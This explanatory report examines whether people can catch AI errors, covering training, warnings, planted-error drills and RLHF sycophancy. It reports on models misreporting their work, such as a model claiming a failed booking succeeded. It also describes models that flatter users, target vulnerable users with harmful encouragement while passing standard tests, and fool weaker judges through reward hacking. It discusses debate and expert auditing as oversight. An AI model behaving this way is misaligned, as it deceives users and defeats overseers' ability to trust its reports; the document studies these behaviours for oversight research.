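The difference in how often students followed wrong advice could easily be due to chance, but the increase in how often they rejected right advice was statistically significant. These averages correspond to a signal detection sensitivity (a measure of how well students told right advice from wrong) of about 0.4 for those who read the full text and 0.7 for the rest. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

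This was a very small experiment, and students spent only about four minutes on the text. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced over-reliance on other AI systems, and in one of them it also reduced under-reliance. So a few minutes of reading can help in some settings but may not in others.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a more active lesson changed people's behaviour in an experiment with 274 American adults. Some of them played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers, and picking the answers that human raters would prefer. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or choose a certain hotel.

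The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower for people who had played the game. The result was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval running from a 1% to a 66% reduction. Resisting persuasion is also different from catching mistakes. People who had played the game were also less likely to give to the charity, even though it was real, so the game may have made them harder to persuade of anything. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, which is another reason not to treat lower trust as a sign of better protection.

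The two-hour workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* seems to have made French students aged 13 to 15 more selective. They learned how language models produce answers and why these can be wrong, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply, and revising the prompt. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems of a kind the workshop hadn't covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

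Students who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for students who hadn't. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often (74.4% and 79.2%). After using an incomplete prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their own final answers were slightly better.

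These results are encouraging, but the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of at random. Also, 27 students who had attended the workshop missed the test, so those who took it may have been more diligent than the full group. The workshop combined explanation with practice, so either could be responsible for the results.

Instruction can also teach people which questions not to ask an AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned about 600 Australian adults without university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither. Both the animation and the images made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, without changing their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. This selective caution fits the definition of useful skepticism better than a general drop in trust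 does, although the researchers measured people's stated intentions, not their behavior.

### Warnings and interface changes

The easiest intervention is to tell people to be careful. Psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested this with an AI that helped people classify images and gave worse advice as the experiment went on. Telling people to be skeptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the researchers' centre, TRR 318.

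A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help people choose which answers to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on false chatbot answers, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, an intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular falsehoods in its answers.

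Descriptions of where a system tends to fail did better, improving both error-checking and reliance in an experiment covering three kinds of task. Citations and visible inconsistencies also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that citations help by making an answer easier to check. That benefit depends on people reading the source closely enough, which the dermatologists who trusted CORA's irrelevant citations did not do.

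*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to a chatbot's answers in a randomized experiment with 400 Americans. One group saw a reminder to verify the answer. A second saw highlighting on the words where the model's confidence was lowest. A third saw the chatbot's reasoning without its final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The comparison group saw ordinary answers.

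Everyone answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answer, saw the advice, and answered again. On the logic questions, where half the advice was right, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1%. If people had always chosen correctly between their first answer and the advice, accuracy would have been 62.1%, 16 points higher.

Leaving out the final answer helped people resist wrong advice on the logic questions, and so did highlighting. People also seemed to adopt less of the right advice, though that decline wasn't statistically significant. On the jars, leaving out the answer again helped people resist wrong advice, but by one measure it also made them use significantly less of the right advice. Only the reminder improved the balance between resisting wrong advice and using right advice, and only on the logic questions (*p*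 = 0.04, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

Bo and colleagues measured this balance with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = (relative AI reliance) / (1 − relative self-reliance)

This ratio is the share of good advice people adopt divided by the share of bad advice they adopt. General suspicion can raise it. The warning in the earlier example lowered both sensitivity and the final score, yet it would raise the ratio from 1.6 (80% / 50%) to 2.0 (60% / 30%). The reminder's effect on the logic questions looks more genuine, because people who saw it adopted more good advice as well as less bad advice. But they saw it only a few times in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

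Showing how confident the AI is could avoid that problem, because the display changes from answer to answer. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw confidence levels relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But the display would mislead people if the AI were just as confident when it was wrong.

Another approach is to require people to check. Trattner describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar (2026) with a misleading AI assistant. One version of the interface only displayed a cue about verification, another required a verification step, and a third made the step optional. Both versions with a step reduced people's trust in the assistant and made it seem less credible. Lower trust was appropriate for this assistant, but to be useful, the step would also have to leave people's trust in an accurate assistant intact. The experiment measured trust at the time,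 so it doesn't show whether people caught more errors or learned to check without being required to.

Having people answer before they see the advice is a milder requirement. Bo and colleagues had everyone do this because they thought showing the advice alongside the question would exaggerate over-reliance, so their experiment can't show how much answering first helps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it alongside two other ways of making people think, one of which was a delay before the advice appeared. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Liu and colleagues, who recorded people's clicks and keypresses as they worked with a chatbot, note that such designs also risk making people reject good advice.

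Taking longer to decide doesn't by itself seem to make people better at checking AI. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who took longer followed less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice.

### Practice on deliberate mistakes

Experiencing a machine's failures can teach people things that a warning doesn't. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of practice, half the students also experienced two faults that the aid failed to report. Every 20 minutes, an experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults.

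In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised on failures. Each group had only about ten students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had practised had also looked at the instruments more often while everything seemed normal.

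When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others failing to notice. The warned students had apparently learned nearly as much from one real failure as the others had from practice. This supports the idea that people can learn from experience if they find out about the failure. However, waiting for a real failure is risky because it may cause an accident.

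However, the practice did not help students catch a different kind of error. At the end of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students made the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong, but followed it anyway. The same laboratory had found the reverse in an earlier experiment, where students who had practised on false diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

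*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that training can't prevent automation bias. The unchecked false diagnoses fit that view, but practice did greatly reduce the specific error it covered. This suggests that someone who has practised spotting a chatbot's invented references may be no better at noticing that its answer leaves out a dangerous side effect.

Airports give their staff this kind of practice during ordinary work. Software for *threat image projection* inserts pictures of guns, knives or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' real bags. If the screener reports the threat, the screen shows at once that it was fictional. If the screener lets the bag through, the screen shows that they missed one. An organisation could do the same with AI answers:

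1. It inserts wrong answers, whose errors it knows, among the assistant's ordinary ones.
2. The reviewer accepts or rejects each answer without knowing which ones are planted.
3. The reviewer learns immediately whether they caught or missed each planted error, and the organisation stops any that they missed from causing harm.
4. The organisation records the results and uses them to decide who needs more practice, and on what.

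Planting errors makes them more common, which counteracts the low-prevalence effect. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and an organisation adds 100 answers with planted errors. The share of wrong answers rises from 1% to 10%. For a reviewer who has a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, as in the earlier calculation, the evidence ratio needed to reject an answer falls from 99 to 9.

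| | No planted errors | 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers caught | 10% | 46% |
| Real errors caught, of 10 | about 1 | about 5 |
| Right answers rejected, of 990 | less than 1 | about 18 |

The reviewer catches about four more real errors, but has to check 100 more answers and wrongly rejects about 17 more right ones. That is worthwhile if an error could kill somebody, but not if it would only spoil a memo. This calculation doesn't assume that the reviewer becomes more skilled. Real reviewers might also improve, but the shift seems to be real, since the bursts of frequent targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried also led people to find more targets and raise more false alarms.

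Airport screeners also get feedback within seconds when they miss a fictional gun, whereas the flight simulator and most chatbot use don't show people what they missed.

Planted errors also measure skill, because the organisation knows how many there were. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If the same reviewer finds six real errors, a reasonable guess is that there were about ten (6 / 0.6) and they missed four. This guess is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A reviewer who learns to recognise the planted errors, perhaps because the organisation reuses the same few, will seem better at finding real errors than they are.

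*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing AI users in a similar way. In a reliance drill, an investigator makes an AI system perform worse and sees whether people follow its advice on problems they would have solved better alone. The investigator can alter the system's answers by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one demonstration, such an instruction made GPT-4o mini give a false but plausible explanation of a heart sound it could usually explain correctly.

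The procedure starts with choosing errors that are neither obvious nor trivial, then weighing realism against risk. An unannounced drill during normal work best shows how people behave, but a doctor might act on a planted error in an emergency. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers time drills to avoid emergencies, or let staff suspend them. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. After a drill, investigators repair any harm and explain the drill's purpose to the people involved. Someone who fails first gets a warning, then a training course if the problem continues.

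Many companies already test their staff with fake scam emails, which Hunter and colleagues see as a model for running and selling reliance drills. They also warn that drills could backfire, because staff who fear being tricked may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

The proposal reports no test of whether drills work. Its pass mark is also flawed, because someone who reports every answer as wrong would catch all the planted errors and pass. A fair drill would have to count the right answers people reject as well.

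### Lessons in judging sources

People can also check a claim without knowing much about AI. Lateral reading, the fact-checkers' habit of leaving a page to check it elsewhere, works on a chatbot's claims as well as on a website's. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) tested it with 499 students in an American city school district, where teachers gave some classes six 50-minute lessons as part of a government course. Students in those classes improved more at judging online sources than students in matched classes without the lessons. The researchers didn't assign classes at random, so some of the difference may come from the teachers or schools.

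Lateral reading suits chatbots because it doesn't require people to find a flaw in the answer, which may read well. But a chatbot's answer often has no author or publisher to look up, so a user has to pick out the claim that matters and search for it, and may then find another AI-written summary. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure isn't lateral reading, because the user hasn't checked another source.

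Large trials of media literacy show that even short advice can help, though not everywhere. Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India, but had no effect in a mostly rural area of northern India. The improvement was still measurable several weeks later in the United States, but not in India. The tips also slightly reduced Americans' belief in mainstream headlines.

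Two trials in Bihar, a poor state in eastern India, suggest that longer media-literacy training works better. In an experiment with 1,224 people, Badrinathan (2021) gave adults about an hour of training at home before the 2019 election. On average, the training didn't make them better at identifying false stories. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues later worked with a state agency on a four-month course for schoolchildren and tested it in a randomized trial with about 13,500 students in 583 villages.

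The children who took the course became significantly better at telling true information from false, and were still better four months after it ended. The lessons were about health, but by then the children had also improved at judging political claims. Their parents improved too. The two trials also differed in the learners' age and the subject taught, so length may not fully explain the results. Still, this is stronger evidence of lasting, transferable skill than there is for any of the AI training described so far.

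A much shorter approach is to teach people to recognise the tactics that false claims share. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified these tactics in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They include borrowed authority, appeals to fear, and hints of a conspiracy. In an experiment with 749 American adults, some people read about the tactics and practised identifying them in three claims, with feedback. They also read a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it uses one. Then they rated how believable 20 new claims were, 13 of which were false and written by AI.

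Overall, the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims did not grow significantly. It grew by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for unfamiliar claims, and hardly at all for familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1, so any gain didn't come from general distrust. The benefit on unfamiliar claims is useful because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. But a chatbot may make a mistake without using persuasive tactics, and nobody retested these people later.

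The reminder may be worth including in any course about errors. When Guo and colleagues gave the list of tactics to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash without the reminder, the model rated true claims as less believable and got worse at separating them from false ones. With the reminder, it separated them better than it had with no briefing. People who read the list without the reminder didn't become more cynical, so the problem may be less serious for humans.

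### Cost, durability and distrust

The studies that tested people latest or on the least familiar material also tended to take the most time.

| Training | Time per person | Last test | Did it carry over? | Effect on judging right answers or true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 4 minutes | Same sitting | No benefit to carry over | More right answers rejected |
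| Tactics of false claims (Guo and colleagues) | One short briefing | Same sitting | To new claims, if unfamiliar | None |
| Practice on missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | 1 hour, after longer preparation | Same day | Not to false diagnoses | Not reported |
| School workshop (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*) | 2 hours | 2 days later | To new science tasks | Good prompts accepted about as often |
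| Course in Bihar | 4 months | 4 months later | From health to politics | Better at telling true from false |

Time per person matters most in programs for whole populations, such as Malta's AI course. For a million people, reading a four-minute text takes about 67,000 hours in total, while a two-hour workshop takes two million hours and also requires teachers. Threat projection has no end date, because people have to keep checking for planted errors for as long as they do the job. That makes sense for airport screeners, nurses or people who approve an AI agent's payments, but it would be hard to justify for everyone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

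Even cheap training can do harm if it makes people distrust good answers. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and people react to a training text as Puppart and Aru's students did. For every 100 answers, they would follow about 0.4 fewer wrong ones (5 × 7%) and reject about 17 more right ones (95 × 18%). That is more than 40 right answers rejected for each mistake avoided. This is only an illustration, because the experiment was far too small to support a firm estimate, and people who reject a right answer often lose only the time it takes to look it up. But general distrust becomes less useful as assistants improve, because there are more right answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to catch.

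Training that tells people where to look avoids much of this waste, but it goes out of date sooner. Teaching people to spot AI pictures by their malformed hands was useful in 2023. The best image generators now rarely make that mistake, so someone taught to look for it might see five normal fingers and conclude that the picture is real.

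## Can ordinary users judge systems that know more than they do?

Training can teach people where to doubt an assistant, but not every subject on which the assistant knows more than they do. Companies also use ratings to train their models, so if users reward answers that are pleasing but wrong, future users may get more of them.

### How a rating becomes a reward

Companies commonly adjust their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between two answers to the same question, or give one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company trains a reward model to score answers by predicting these judgments, then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly. If raters don't notice an error, it won't lower the answer's score.

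Suppose raters see a confident wrong answer beside a hedged right one, and prefer the wrong one in 6 of 10 cases. A standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A 60% preference means that the wrong answer scores about 0.41 higher, because ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give the higher-scoring answer. In an idealised version,

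odds of the wrong answer after training = odds before × e^(0.41 / β)

where β measures how strongly the company holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the assistant originally gave each answer half the time.

| β | How often the assistant gives the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into something the assistant does almost every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically, assuming unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence of such a preference from an analysis of human ratings, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

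It doesn't take many skilled raters to reverse the result. If skilled raters prefer the right answer 9 times in 10 and the others prefer the wrong one 6 times in 10, the two answers tie when skilled raters supply a fifth of the ratings (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5). With any larger share, training favours the right answer.

Some ratings contain little information about truth. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta AI to predict when users would give a message a "love" reaction. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the messages it scored highest were often warm farewells. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

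### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

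User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it because of the users' response. The company later said this was the wrong decision.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

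Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for being right.

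| Task | What earned the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted public preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. Their wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, and the code became harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actually being correct, it misled people far less often.

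However, these figures may largely reflect faults in the experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported "major bugs" that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much real assistants mislead people.

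Carroll also co-led *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), which found a different danger in training on approval. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user would reward that.

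Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change. Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of booking instead.

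Skilled raters can't outvote the rest if the model can tell the two groups apart, because it can please each group separately. Williams and colleagues show that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. They didn't test real users, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic.

### Why people reward flattery

People may reward a flattering answer even when they know the subject as well as anyone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

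In one experiment, which Cheng and colleagues first reported in a 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a flattering version rated themselves 25% higher than the other group on a scale of how right they had been, and were 10% less willing to make amends. The two groups should have been in the right about equally often, so flattery must have distorted some people's judgment. People who talked to the flattering version also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

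People can like flattery without noticing it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that users are unlikely to notice it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people given a choice of assistants picked a flattering one because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because its advice was better.

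Telling people about the flattery doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. It reduced how right they felt by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03, so it may have helped a little.

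Companies that want a more accurate assistant may have to accept lower ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Its final answers were correct 81.9% of the time when it was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when it was told to agree. In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of these versions or a more mildly flattering one. Users of the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for users of the ordinary version, and trusted the assistant less.

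These people never saw how the versions did on the factual questions, so they didn't knowingly choose the less accurate one. The instructions may have made the accuracy-first version colder as well as less agreeable. If tone was the problem, a company might be able to fix it without giving up accuracy.

### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

A person doesn't always need to know more than the assistant to check its work. If an assistant writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, however hard the proof was to find. The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, mention OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. They add that judging scientific explanations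 and new hypotheses often takes more than checking a final answer.

Tests do something similar for code, if there are enough of them. A program that fails on 10% of inputs will pass three randomly chosen tests 73% of the time (0.9^3), but it will pass 34 tests only about 3% of the time (0.9^34). The people in Wen and colleagues' pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, while the full benchmark had about 34. Training makes this gap more serious, because a model rewarded for passing easy tests may fail mainly on inputs that nobody thinks to try.

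Other work has no quick test of this kind.

| Output | What a user can check | What is still hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks every step | Whether it proves the intended statement |
| Code | Whether it passes tests | Cases that the tests leave out |
| Long report | A sample of claims against their sources | What the report omits, and whether its conclusions follow |
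| Personal advice | Whether it fits the facts of the user's life | What would have happened otherwise |
| Forecast | Whether the reasoning makes sense | Whether it will come true |

Spot checks of a long report can easily miss errors. If 5 of its 100 claims are wrong, a reader who checks 10 at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of them. Even specialists don't fully agree about work of this kind. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three social scientists with doctoral-level expertise graded 280 AI-assisted research projects. Their average agreement was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

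Expertise may hardly help with forecasts. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of A/B tests, in which companies try two versions of a product on different users. All had run such tests for at least two years, but they were right only 48.5% of the time, and no more often when they were confident. Their majority vote was correct in 24 of 50 cases. For this kind of work, waiting for the result or running a small trial is better than finding a cleverer judge.

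### A second model's opinion

When no test can check a piece of work, a judge might ask another AI model to look for flaws. In *ExCritique* (2026), people who used an interactive critique tool found more faulty AI explanations than people with a simpler tool. But a critique can also steer the judge. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could reflect what the critique happened to mention, but with only four people, this is a hint at most.

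A critic can also help when the judge is an AI model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems. Without a critic, the stronger model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and fell much less afterwards. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

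The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for useful explanation.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They expected that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

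*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages. A 2023 experiment found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this situation, but without a hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

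Relying on a single adviser can be worse than having no help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which more capable advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often whether or not the advisers were right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after hearing from one adviser. People who ask an ordinary chatbot usually hear from only one adviser too.

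Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific topics. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, whereas it went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, and debate helped correct some of these errors.

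But people guessing between two answers would be right half the time, and in a group this size, 57.6% isn't clearly better than that. The nine-point difference between the final scores could also be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question first did not improve accuracy further.

A majority vote helps when people are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If 15 people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 79% of the time. Voting didn't help the practitioners predicting A/B tests because individually they did no better than chance.

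Debate also gives a skilled debater more chances to mislead. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' experiment, 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. One side sometimes used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick.

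Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side arguing for the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers had told the models to use the tricks and kept only debates in which a trick had changed an AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. Among people who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This might mean judges should look for evidence they can check before comparing arguments, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to do this.

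Researchers can score these debates only because they already know the answers. For advice or forecasts, they would have to assume that the same methods still work. Even when the answers are known, the methods may work less well on stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games, which found that debate worked best but that all four worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

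### Who should do the checking?

One position is that society needs competent users because institutions see only part of what happens. OpenAI's flattering update passed the company's tests, and user feedback helped the company recognise the problem within two days of release. Standard tests also missed the targeted behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Users know things that no auditor does, such as whether they left out half the story when they asked for advice about a quarrel. Companies may also tolerate some faults. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery that keeps people coming back.

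The other position is that expert evaluators, auditors and automated checks must do most of the oversight. People miss most planted errors in many experiments, and they often prefer the assistant that flatters them. When a company fixes a fault in a model, it protects every user, including those who would never have noticed the fault. In the GPT-4o case, a few expert testers sensed something wrong with a model that trial users liked. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that companies need to improve how models behave, because labels alone don't protect users.

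The case for experts is stronger when a fault affects many people in the same way, because a few alert users can then be enough to expose it, as with the invented court case. If 1% of 10,000 misled users report a fault, the company gets about 100 reports to investigate. This fails if hardly anyone recognises the fault, so experts also have to look for faults that users like.

Users' competence matters more when the harm depends on one person's circumstances, or when it happens before anyone else can check the answer. An auditor can establish that an assistant gives bad legal advice in 3% of cases, but can't tell a particular tenant whether the answer they got is wrong. The tenant can still see that a mistake would be serious and ask a housing adviser.

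Experts need authority as well as skill. OpenAI's testers raised a concern, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval. It has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user tests look good. Outside auditors may also need access that companies don't normally give them. Williams and colleagues suggest that finding behaviour aimed at a small group may require inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversations used in training, and usually only the developer can do that.

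## What would it take to build this competence across a population?

Governments have started to combine access with instruction. Malta makes people take a course before they get a free subscription, and Estonia trains teachers as well as giving students an AI app. But so far these programs have released figures only on accounts, completed courses and satisfied users, not on how many of an assistant's mistakes people catch.

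### Malta's course and free subscription

In May 2026 Malta launched AI għal Kulħadd ("AI for All"), a free online course in Maltese and English for residents aged 14 and over. People who finish it get a year of either ChatGPT Plus (a paid version of ChatGPT) or Microsoft 365 with its Copilot assistant. The course takes about two hours, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). Participants need a state electronic identity to register. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which leads the program, lists three compulsory modules on its page *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*: AI fundamentals and critical use, AI for everyday life, and AI for learning. Optional modules cover subjects such as job-seeking and running a business.

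The authority says that participants learn to identify unreliable AI outputs, but the course's quizzes probably don't show whether they can. A BusinessNow.mt reporter finished the course in about an hour. *I tried Malta's new AI literacy course* describes advice on protecting private data and writing clear prompts, and multiple-choice questions on the material just covered. A participant could correctly answer a question about whether chatbots invent references and still fail to spot an invented one.

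The program does plan to measure more than completion. In *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme*, Seychell, the program's lead researcher, explains that every learner gets an anonymous profile on five dimensions: understanding how AI works, writing prompts, ethical evaluation, using tools, and "strategic oversight", which means knowing when not to use AI. Seychell promised to publish the measuring instrument later in 2026. Comparing these profiles across ages, regions and education levels could show the government who needs more help. Knowing when not to use AI is part of useful skepticism, but none of the five dimensions is specifically about finding errors in new answers.

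The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reports that by early July more than 29,000 people had started the course and 15,839 had finished it. By early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000, or roughly 6% of the population, had finished. Many of them probably used chatbots already, since GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?* reports that 46.5% of the population used generative AI before the launch. The article also describes the free subscription as an incentive to finish the lessons, which is a better use of it than giving it away alone.

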